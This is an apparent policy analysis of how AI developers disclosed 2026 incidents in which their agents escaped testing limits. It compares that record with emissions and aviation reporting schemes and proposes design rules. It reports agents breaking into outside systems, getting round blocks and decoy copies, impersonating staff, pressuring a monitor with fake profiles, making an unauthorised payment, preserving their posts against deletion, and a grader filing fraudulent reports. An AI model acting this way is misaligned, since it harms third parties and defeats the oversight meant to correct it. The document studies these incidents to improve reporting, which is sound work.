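In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. No American law clearly required them to tell the public, and some of what OpenAI and Anthropic published was embarrassing. But the companies' accounts often appeared months after the events and followed no common format. In several of the best-known cases, someone else disclosed the incident first. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were, and the companies probably don't either.

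### How the main cases came to light

Some accounts give only the month of an event, so a few of these dates are approximate.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 10–12 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, around August | OpenAI told the government in September |
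| OpenAI model makes an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | OpenAI, in mid-October |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic, by October |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic told the police in early October |
| Agents tested by Trajectory Labs attack Epoch AI's website | October | At least Trajectory, during the test | Both organisations, on 13 November |

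The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the most fully documented incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw the first signs in late May, when agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing soon resumed. The agents began targeting Hugging Face on 10 July.

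Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. The company made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI later said it had gone public "the very next day". That is correct counting from 20 July. The internal team had seen the first signs about eight weeks earlier, although in May there was no breach of Hugging Face to disclose.

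California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI notified the European authorities, though it's disputed whether it had to.

Disclosure went worse in the Medicare case. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past the restrictions on a government statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering this, then emailed a general public inbox. It had wanted to finish its internal investigation first, and later apologised for waiting.

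Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. Otherwise, the State Department might never have worked out where the 20 incomplete forms came from. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the case prompted the White House task force to demand immediate disclosure, which the task force called "not optional".

The last case in the table involved two much smaller organisations. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but the agents twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to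 the real one.

Nobody was hurt and no regulator asked for a report, but both organisations published reports on the same day. Trajectory's report covers its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely thinks each organisation was honest because it was certain the other would publish. That seems plausible, since readers could have checked a flattering account from either one against the other's report.

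### OpenAI's series of reports

The largest set of voluntary reports comes from OpenAI. On 16 September the company released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Misalignment means a model ignores its instructions or does things its developer didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted. The company also began a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

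A month later the series had 19 cases. They ran from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four most recently disclosed all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

OpenAI rated two of those four as critical. In one, a government website blocked a model's request, and the model bypassed the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The reports include the model's written reasoning, which is often unflattering. For example, the model that made the cryptocurrency payment used a wallet it had found in public, and its reasoning described the money as "effectively abandoned".

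The 19 cases are only part of what OpenAI has found. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of possible contact with its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent hacked the organisation, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. One case can also involve many organisations, so subtracting 19 from 100 doesn't give the number of unpublished incidents.

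The review behind these notices covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day.

### What outsiders made public first

OpenAI did not volunteer what it now calls the wiki incident. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report on a German software developers' wiki that OpenAI's agents had been using to swap information. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When a moderator started deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name beginning with ZZZ.

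OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company stayed silent for weeks.

The company explained that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be covered in publications such as system cards, which developers release with new models to describe their tests. It had given Hugging Face the standard response to a security breach. This explanation has some merit. The Next Web notes that the European code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well. But the moderator who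 was deleting the pages by hand would probably have wanted to know where they came from.

OpenAI then wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Eleven days after that acknowledgement, it published its framework. OpenAI may already have been working on one, but the outside report at least made further delay awkward.

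The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, made another case public on 4 August. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring the project. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes of its own, also on 4 August.

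Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

That makes four well-known cases in which a victim, a group of researchers, a government tester or a newspaper disclosed an incident before the developer did. There are probably more, since Merken and Scarcella mention further incidents that outside researchers have linked to OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI already knew about the wiki, and Google presumably knew about Gemini's break-ins for at least some of those two months. Only in the Hugging Face case does an outsider clearly seem to have noticed the damage before the developer did.

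Four is also a poor guide to how many incidents developers have kept quiet. The researchers could reconstruct the wiki incident because the site had kept its edit history, including the deleted pages. Outsiders have no such record of incidents on a developer's own servers.

### Which developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most. After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It announced this on 30 July. Anthropic argued that companies test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. This is a fair reason to test models, but not to test them where they can reach other people's computers.

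According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Meta has disclosed at least one case, in which a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm let Meta's model reach another company's systems. Google confirmed the Gemini case when asked. xAI, which signed the same White House accord as these four, and the main Chinese developers don't seem to have published comparable reports about their agents.

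Participation is high for a voluntary scheme, at least among the leading American companies, and far higher than it was under 1605(b). But high participation is easier to achieve with so few developers, and a company that confirmed one case to a reporter counts the same as one that published 19.

xAI's silence is also hard to interpret, because, as in Dye's model, outsiders don't know whether the company has any bad news to hide.

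Responsibility is less clear when one company's model escapes from another company's test. That happened with Google and Meta, and the British institute ran the test in the Mythos 5 case. The developer, the tester and the victim may each hold part of the evidence, and each can reasonably expect someone else to report. In the Epoch case, Trajectory was the tester and took responsibility. In Anthropic's case, members of Congress asked whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, which was also involved in the tests, had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the logs. Rep. Casar's office asked again in a follow-up letter because Anthropic's reply hadn't addressed these questions. Anthropic has published a long report on its breakouts and agreed to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

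### How good the reports are

The best reports are very good. OpenAI's full account of the Hugging Face breach includes a dated timeline and covers what its staff missed beforehand. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report on the same day, 26 August. None of the voluntary emissions schemes produced anything like this for even one reporter.

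The account also explains causes, and other developers can act on that explanation without knowing anything about OpenAI's network. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. So the trouble mostly arose while the agents were stuck on problems that may have had no solution.

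Most cases get much less detail. OpenAI's reports on how agents affected other organisations gave anonymised summaries of types of activity, such as bypassing access controls or using exposed credentials, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI also didn't name the website with the hospital data. Anonymity may protect a victim whose security is still weak, but it prevents others from asking the victim for its version of events.

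First accounts can also be incomplete without being wrong. In August OpenAI said that the events around Hugging Face had not affected its customers' data. In late September it reported that other agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to third-party services, and that it was removing users' images from hosting sites. The statements concern different events, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the August report would have had too favorable a view of what OpenAI's agents had done with data.

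OpenAI also acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach primarily as a security issue and only later as a result of misaligned behaviour. Revising an account this way is a normal part of investigating something new, and it is a good reason for companies to update their early reports, as OpenAI has.

AI developers don't share a format for reporting incidents. OpenAI's framework sets out what its own reports should include, but other developers don't have to follow it. Anthropic has put many of its cases in system cards. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which also draws on an assessment of AI companies in early 2026, includes 24 incidents from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. It reports that many of the public descriptions contained too little information to grade the incidents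 easily.

Of those 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the 21 came from the documentation for a single model, Mythos Preview. A company that describes its tests at length will dominate any collection like this, so Anthropic's seven-eighths share doesn't mean its models caused that share of all AI incidents.

Outside databases don't solve the problem of incomplete disclosure, because they often start from the developer's account. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Hugging Face* page, for instance, begins with what OpenAI reported.

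None of the developers seems to publish a rate of incidents, such as the number per million agent runs. OpenAI's August account comes closest, with charts showing how often agents probed forbidden systems or communicated without permission during one training run. Both became more common as training went on. But the charts measure behaviour in that run alone, and most of it probably affected nobody outside the company.

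### Incidents that companies miss

In the cases with enough dates to tell, most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip, then told the police within a couple of weeks. OpenAI took more than two months to discover the cryptocurrency payment, then made it public within about six weeks. In the Medicare case, the agent's breach went unnoticed for roughly twice as long as OpenAI then waited to tell the government.

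In October 2026, METR found gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents, and a firm can't report incidents that its monitoring misses. According to Forlini, OpenAI says it has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations.

Wider monitoring should help, but AI models do much of the checking, and they make mistakes too. An automated grader marked correct some of the responses from the model that downloaded the hospital data. In the case from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. In OpenAI's review of its old records, AI systems pick out possible cases for human investigators, so people may never see an incident the software misses.

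### How candid have the companies been?

Companies that cared only about their image would not have published most of this. OpenAI let outside investigators publish their own findings about its worst incident. It also released transcripts in which its models write that what they are doing may be unethical and then do it anyway. Some of the published cases, such as the grader's fraudulent reports, would probably never have become public if OpenAI had not disclosed them. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip in the same month that it filed to sell shares to the public, when looking careless could have lowered the share price.

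Safety writers have given AI companies credit for disclosing incidents. In July, OpenAI described a misaligned internal model that it had taken offline while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for disclosing the problem and for taking the model offline, and called the disclosure "one hell of a candid report". He adds that OpenAI didn't share the report on its official account because it worried that people would dismiss the report as self-promotional hype.

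That worry is reasonable, and it suggests a limit to how much credit the companies deserve. A report that a model got past its developer's security also advertises the model's capability, so an AI company can benefit from disclosing bad news in a way that a power company with rising emissions can't. It benefits much less from admitting that it notified a government a month late, or that it left a stranger to clean up 17,000 posts.

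The companies still choose what to disclose and when, which is the argument against relying on their candour. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It also describes the investigations that followed as limited and voluntary, and says they left important questions open.

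Cases where outsiders have their own evidence are the fairest test of a company's candour, and the results are mixed. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident held up when outsiders investigated, but the company said nothing about the wiki and was slow to tell the Australian government. Google disclosed its incident only after a newspaper contacted it. Anthropic reported the false police tip soon after discovering it. The leading developers have disclosed far more than American law required, but their record is too uneven to assume that they have told the public about every serious incident.

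### What nobody can conclude without a total

Without a total, more published incidents don't mean a more dangerous company. Suppose two invented developers have these records.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 10 |
| Share it detects and publishes | 95 percent | 20 percent |
| Published incidents | 19 | 2 |
| True rate per million runs | 2 | 10 |

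The public sees only the fourth row, where A looks almost ten times as bad as B, even though A's agents cause a fifth as many incidents per run as B's. The published record isn't enough to tell whether the real comparison between OpenAI and Google looks like this or whether the company with more published cases has more dangerous agents.

Nor can it show whether incidents are becoming more common. Imagine that a developer improves its safeguards, so that incidents fall from 100 a year to 60, and at the same time improves its monitoring, so that it detects 80 percent of them instead of 20 percent. If it publishes everything it finds, the count goes from:

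0.20 × 100 = 20

to:

0.80 × 60 = 48

Published incidents more than double while actual incidents fall by 40 percent. OpenAI has been tightening its safeguards and widening its monitoring since July, so its incident count could rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how its models behave.

The same problem affects the cluster of OpenAI cases in May and June. The company was training several new research models then and later restricted their internet access, so incidents may really have been more common in those months. But investigators looking into the Hugging Face breach would naturally have started with the weeks before it, and a later search might find just as many incidents in other months.

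OpenAI's review could provide a total number of incidents for one company over one period, if the company publishes how many agent runs it searched, how many incidents it found and how many it thinks its software missed. The review was still under way in early October, and OpenAI expected to notify more organisations.

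## Where does the comparison between emissions and AI incidents fail?

The comparison is weakest on measurement, because AI incidents are harder to count than emissions. A utility can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from its fuel bills, but an AI developer first has to notice that something went wrong and then decide whether it counts as an incident. Voluntary incident reports are therefore an even worse measure of the overall problem than voluntary emissions reports were. But one good incident report can teach other developers something even if most incidents are never reported, and American aviation has used voluntary reports this way for fifty years.

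### Incidents have to be noticed and judged

A utility knows that it burns coal, but an AI developer can easily miss an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Monitors could well miss a larger share when an agent misbehaves. Customers complain when a service stops working, but probably nobody complains when an agent quietly copies a file.

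AI models can also make incidents harder to detect, whereas a utility's boiler could not tamper with its fuel meter. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

Once a developer has noticed something, it still has to decide how to count it. If an agent uses one stolen password to enter 30 servers in a night, the developer could count one incident or 30. Sidhu and colleagues list this kind of question as an open problem. Emissions reporters argued about who owned emissions, but they had an agreed unit for counting them, the tonne of carbon dioxide.

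Companies may use this room for judgement in their own favour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes research on American data breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

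These differences make voluntary AI reporting more likely to fail. Some utilities left out their total emissions even though everyone knew they had the data. AI developers have a better excuse for not reporting, because they will often be able to say truthfully that they don't have the data.

Among emissions, methane leaks are the closest match to AI incidents, but regulators can prescribe an average leak rate for a valve. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an AI agent breaks its rules.

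### A low count can be bad news

If two power companies generate the same amount of electricity and follow the same accounting rules, the one with lower emissions is cleaner. But a developer that reports fewer incidents isn't necessarily safer, as the example of developers A and B showed. Poor detection alone is enough to mislead readers. Suppose two other hypothetical developers run the same number of agents, have the same number of incidents and publish every incident they find. The one that detects fewer of its incidents will publish a lower count and look safer.

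| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 40 |
| Share detected | 75 percent | 10 percent |
| Published incidents | 30 | 4 |
| Incidents nobody noticed | 10 | 36 |

D is probably more dangerous than C, because it can't fix the causes of 36 incidents it doesn't know about, yet it looks more than seven times as safe. Neither company has lied or left anything out, so a ban on selective disclosure wouldn't help.

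If customers or insurers judge developers by these counts, C also has a reason to monitor less. Cutting its detection rate from 75 to 50 percent would change its published total to:

0.50 × 40 = 20

An AI company could publish a third fewer incidents by looking less hard for them, with no improvement in safety. A utility that calculates its emissions from fuel bills can't lower its total this way. Voluntary AI reporting is therefore more likely to fail if readers use it to rank companies, and the ranking would penalise the companies that look hardest for problems.

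### Admitting failures instead of claiming achievements

Companies could use the 1605(b) registry to claim achievements, but filing an incident report means admitting a failure. An incident scheme could therefore get hardly any reports, whereas the registry's main problem was that its reports were flattering.

Non-participation is probably a larger danger for AI reporting than misleading reports are, because a flattering report at least gives outsiders something to compare with other records.

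Some critics think that AI companies gain from alarming news about their own products. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The linguist Emily Bender calls such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks they distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. An article in the trade journal DRJ accepts that Anthropic isn't lying, but argues that AI companies select and frame real risks to suit their commercial position, which is close to accusing them of selective disclosure.

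Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the companies' side. People at the labs work with unreleased models and think the danger is real, but almost any way they explain this sounds suspicious. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up progress, critics see the warning as hypocrisy or marketing.

Both sides could be right, since a sincere warning can still attract customers. But the criticism applies better to predictions about future models than to incident reports, which describe specific events that a victim can often confirm. If alarming reports bring useful publicity, at least more companies will take part.

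Harmless incidents should also be easier to admit. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, much of what developers could learn comes from events that are only mildly embarrassing. Partial reporting is also more useful for AI incidents than it was for emissions. A registry that covers 13 percent of emissions reveals little about the other 87 percent, while a good account of one near miss can help every developer that has the same weakness.

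### What a report can give away

Unlike a power station's emissions total, an AI incident report could help an attacker, which is one reason California exempts such reports from its public records law. Wei and Heim distinguish between safety hazards, which people have to share to learn from them, and security vulnerabilities, which can be risky to share. A company can patch an ordinary software flaw and then publish it. A model's bad behaviour is harder to fix because it happens only some of the time, so the company may have to wait much longer before safely publishing the details.

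This gives developers a good reason to withhold information, and a developer that only wants to avoid embarrassment can cite the same reason. Public voluntary reporting is therefore more likely to fail.

Confidential sharing avoids part of the problem. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that how they implement or use the agreement is unclear.

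### The effect of having so few developers

There are so few leading AI developers that an official could probably telephone them all in a day, whereas millions of businesses were invited to report emissions under 1605(b). The small number makes it easier to get every leading developer to take part, and to notice when one doesn't.

Covering every AI incident is harder than covering all emissions. Other companies build products on a developer's models, and they may be the only ones to see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble observing incidents at all.

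Having few developers also makes anonymity difficult. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends sorting reports into categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. Suppose six developers file nine reports in a year and officials sort them into three categories. Each category would have about three reports, and anyone who follows the news could probably guess who filed some of them. Officials could merge the categories, but then readers would learn only that there were nine incidents. A scheme that relies on anonymity is therefore more likely to fail in AI than in an industry with thousands of companies.

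### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation provides the strongest evidence that people will volunteer reports of their own failures. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

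The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided to collect such reports. It asked NASA to collect them because it thought its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

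Anyone can file a report, but most come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, flight attendants and mechanics. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes identifying details from the report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) commits the agency not to ask for these details, and states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

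Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find the person at fault, but it won't impose a fine or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

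The returned strip is the reporter's proof, so a pilot who has made a mistake has a selfish reason to report it quickly.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally gets more than 10,000, and has had over 2.3 million in total. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates about 126,000 aviation reports for that year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from their internal reporting systems. So individuals write the reports, but about 85 percent reach NASA with a company's cooperation. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or:

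$3,000,000 ÷ 126,000 ≈ $24 per report

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If they see a hazard, they can send an anonymised alert to someone who can fix it, but NASA can't order anyone to do so. After an alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed piece of pavement for an active one.

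### Why ASRS counts aren't accident rates

Walsh's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called a surge in reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". Treating more reports as a good sign is a sensible way to avoid punishing people for reporting, but the surge is weak evidence of a better culture. The final count for 2023 was 106,087, 62 percent more than the 65,656 for 2020. But far fewer planes flew in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the 2023 count was slightly below the 107,879 for 2019.

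To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how much flying took place. The National Academies criticized a separate NASA survey of pilots because its published data left out the number of flights. Even with that number, ASRS reports would give only the rate at which people report events, which depends on whether they know about the system and want to use it. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and air traffic controllers filed 266. That doesn't mean pilots had 18 times as many problems, especially since controllers also have their own reporting program.

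NASA also doesn't check whether most reports are true. The FAA gives the example of turbulence, where even senior pilots' estimates of how far the aircraft dropped often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. It advises against using ASRS reports to determine trends, but recommends them for finding hazards. After fifty years and millions of reports, aviation's best-known voluntary system still can't establish whether its industry is getting safer, which many people would want an AI incident registry to do.

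### The mandatory system beside it

ASRS doesn't handle accidents. NASA passes any accident report to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the reporter's identity attached. The NTSB investigates accidents but has no regulatory power.

eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, including some near misses, such as an airliner landing on a taxiway at a public airport. Operators must also preserve the wreckage, recordings and records. An airline therefore can't avoid an investigation by not volunteering information.

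According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a single European aviation regulation includes both mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires officials to remove identifying details, and shows that reporting can be mandatory without reporters being punished.

Even the combined American system can fail. Collecting reports helps only if someone connects them and acts on what they find. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the design of the local airspace posed an intolerable risk. Kent (2026), who teaches flight crew management, lists a lack of effective data sharing and analysis as one of the contributing factors.

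### Which of these conditions does AI development meet?

AI development meets few of the conditions that seem to have made ASRS work.

| Condition in American aviation | AI development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An independent body receives voluntary reports | No established equivalent |
| The reporter is one of many thousands | A few companies, though with many employees |
| Reporting protects people from a penalty they fear | Little comparable protection |
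| The law requires reports of accidents and some near misses | Mostly only after serious harm |
| Independent investigators examine accidents | Only when companies agree |

The lack of independent investigators may be especially damaging. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that companies tend to suppress incident reports, or regulators to politicise them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate. GovAI points out that even the European Union doesn't require an independent investigation of AI incidents.

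The immunity would also be hard to copy. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so a promise not to do so is valuable. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to worry about being fired, which a regulator's promise not to impose a fine would not prevent. Companies worry about lawsuits, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* identifies legal exposure as a reason they may be reluctant to share information.

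Wei and Heim add that competition between AI developers may discourage reporting. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have almost no unions. AI incidents also happen in many industries, so reports would have to come from a much wider range of people.

Copying ASRS's confidentiality and having NASA run the program does not guarantee participation. NASA runs a railway version that also promises confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A likely reason for the difference is that the railway program works through agreements with individual companies, whereas pilots can report to ASRS without their airline's approval. Voluntary AI reporting currently looks more like the railway version because it depends mainly on companies agreeing to take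 part.

Aviation also has a system for organisations, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, where companies and government agencies share information about risks. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) says that in October 2026 the FAA exempted most of the information these organisations volunteer from public records requests, because it thought they might otherwise withhold it. The exemption doesn't cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. Even after half a century of successful reporting by individuals in aviation, the FAA evidently thought companies needed more protection before they would be frank.

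Employees of AI companies could also report as individuals, which would make it easier to hide who was reporting. But the details of a serious incident would often identify the company, and perhaps only a few people there would have seen the logs.

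## Which design features would keep AI incident reporting from failing the same way?

The evidence best supports designing an AI incident scheme to cover the whole company, list the companies that are supposed to report, and define in advance what counts as an incident. Outside checks, penalties and legal protection for companies that report candidly probably matter too, but the emissions schemes hardly tried them. Any ranking of these features is partly a judgement, because no registry changed one rule at a time.

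A voluntary scheme could adopt most of these features now. It would need a law to cover companies that refuse to join and to obtain records that companies would rather not share.

### Cover the whole company

American Electric Power reported 108 projects to 1605(b) without giving a company-wide total, but it accepted a company-wide goal in Climate Leaders, where the rules required one. Of the design features considered here, requiring company-wide coverage is supported by the most direct comparison.

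For an AI developer, covering the whole company means reporting on its models in training, testing and internal use as well as in products. The voluntary federal practices from October 2026 already concentrate on the early stages, especially on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards (gHale 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). The rule should also apply when a contractor runs the model. Google's and Meta's models got into other companies' systems during tests at outside firms. After power companies had to report on their large plants, emission rates rose at their exempt plants. If a scheme exempted contractors, a developer could end up running its riskiest tests with them, perhaps without anyone planning it.

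The burden of this falls on the developer, mostly as monitoring that it should be doing anyway. Developers test models to provoke bad behaviour, and they may test less if they have to report everything they provoke. A workable rule is to require a report from testing only when a model reaches something outside the test environment or a safeguard stops it on the way out. If a model lies to a tester in a staged scenario, the developer can describe that in the system card, as it does now.

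### List the companies and require nil reports

Nobody had a list of American emitters, so the officials running the voluntary 1605(b) registry couldn't follow up with companies that didn't report. EPA's mandatory program specifies which types of facility must report, and it covers about half of national emissions, compared with the registry's 13 percent. Much of that difference comes from the legal requirement to report, so at most part of it is due to specifying the facility types.

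The operator of an AI incident reporting scheme would publish the names of the frontier developers, and each developer would file a report every quarter. A company with nothing to report would file a nil report signed by a senior executive. Signing a false nil report is riskier than staying silent because the report is a statement, and in California it might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

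This would take a few hours a quarter for a company that already monitors its agents. Starting in January 2027, New York will require disclosure statements from large developers, and any other scheme could use them as a starting point for its own list.

It makes sense to require nil reports from only a handful of developers and accept incident reports from anyone. Matias and Zhang would object to a list that short, because they want reports from companies that deploy models as well as those that train them. But developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and no office could collect a nil report for each one.

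### Fix the triggers and include near misses

Under 1605(b), a utility could choose the baseline that made its results for the year look best. AI developers have similar freedom when they decide whether something was an incident. Even the federal definition of a near miss requires the developer to estimate a risk. Wei and Heim define a near miss more broadly, as any event that could have caused harm but didn't, which suits research better than a legal form.

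A list of observable events would leave less to argue about. A report could be due whenever an agent does any of these things without authorisation, or tries to:

- connect to a system outside its permitted network
- use a password or key that nobody gave it
- switch off or alter its monitoring
- send a message or payment to someone outside the company
- copy model weights

An agent that enters 30 servers with one stolen password would count as one incident with 30 affected systems.

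The main danger is the volume of reports. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) tells developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities." If they do, blocked attempts may be very common, and officials would have to pay people to read about them. Developers could instead report a near miss individually only when the last working safeguard stopped it, and give a quarterly count of the rest. The list will also go out of date, so the operator should revise it every year and add an "other" category for failures nobody expected.

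### Let other people report too

Researchers caught the utilities' selective reporting because the same companies had to file fuel records with another agency. AI incidents have no equivalent of fuel records, but they often have witnesses, as the Hugging Face and wiki cases did.

A scheme could take reports from victims, evaluators, cloud providers and employees, and compare them with the developer's. Under the federal practices, developers should open a channel for affected third parties. Those reports should also go to the scheme's operator, because otherwise the developer controls both its own account and theirs. Evaluators may be the easiest group to recruit. Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for the testing industry after Trajectory's agents attacked its website. Neely lists them as informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

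A second set of reports also helps with the missing total. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents in a year, outsiders report 10, and five are on both lists. The developer reported half of the incidents that outsiders knew about. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, the total is about:

20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40

The number of AI incidents can be estimated from the overlap between the developer's list and a list of outsiders' reports, a method ecologists use to count fish. The estimate is probably too low for AI, because victims often tell the developer what they saw, so the two lists overlap more than they would by chance. It also leaves out incidents that no outsider could have noticed.

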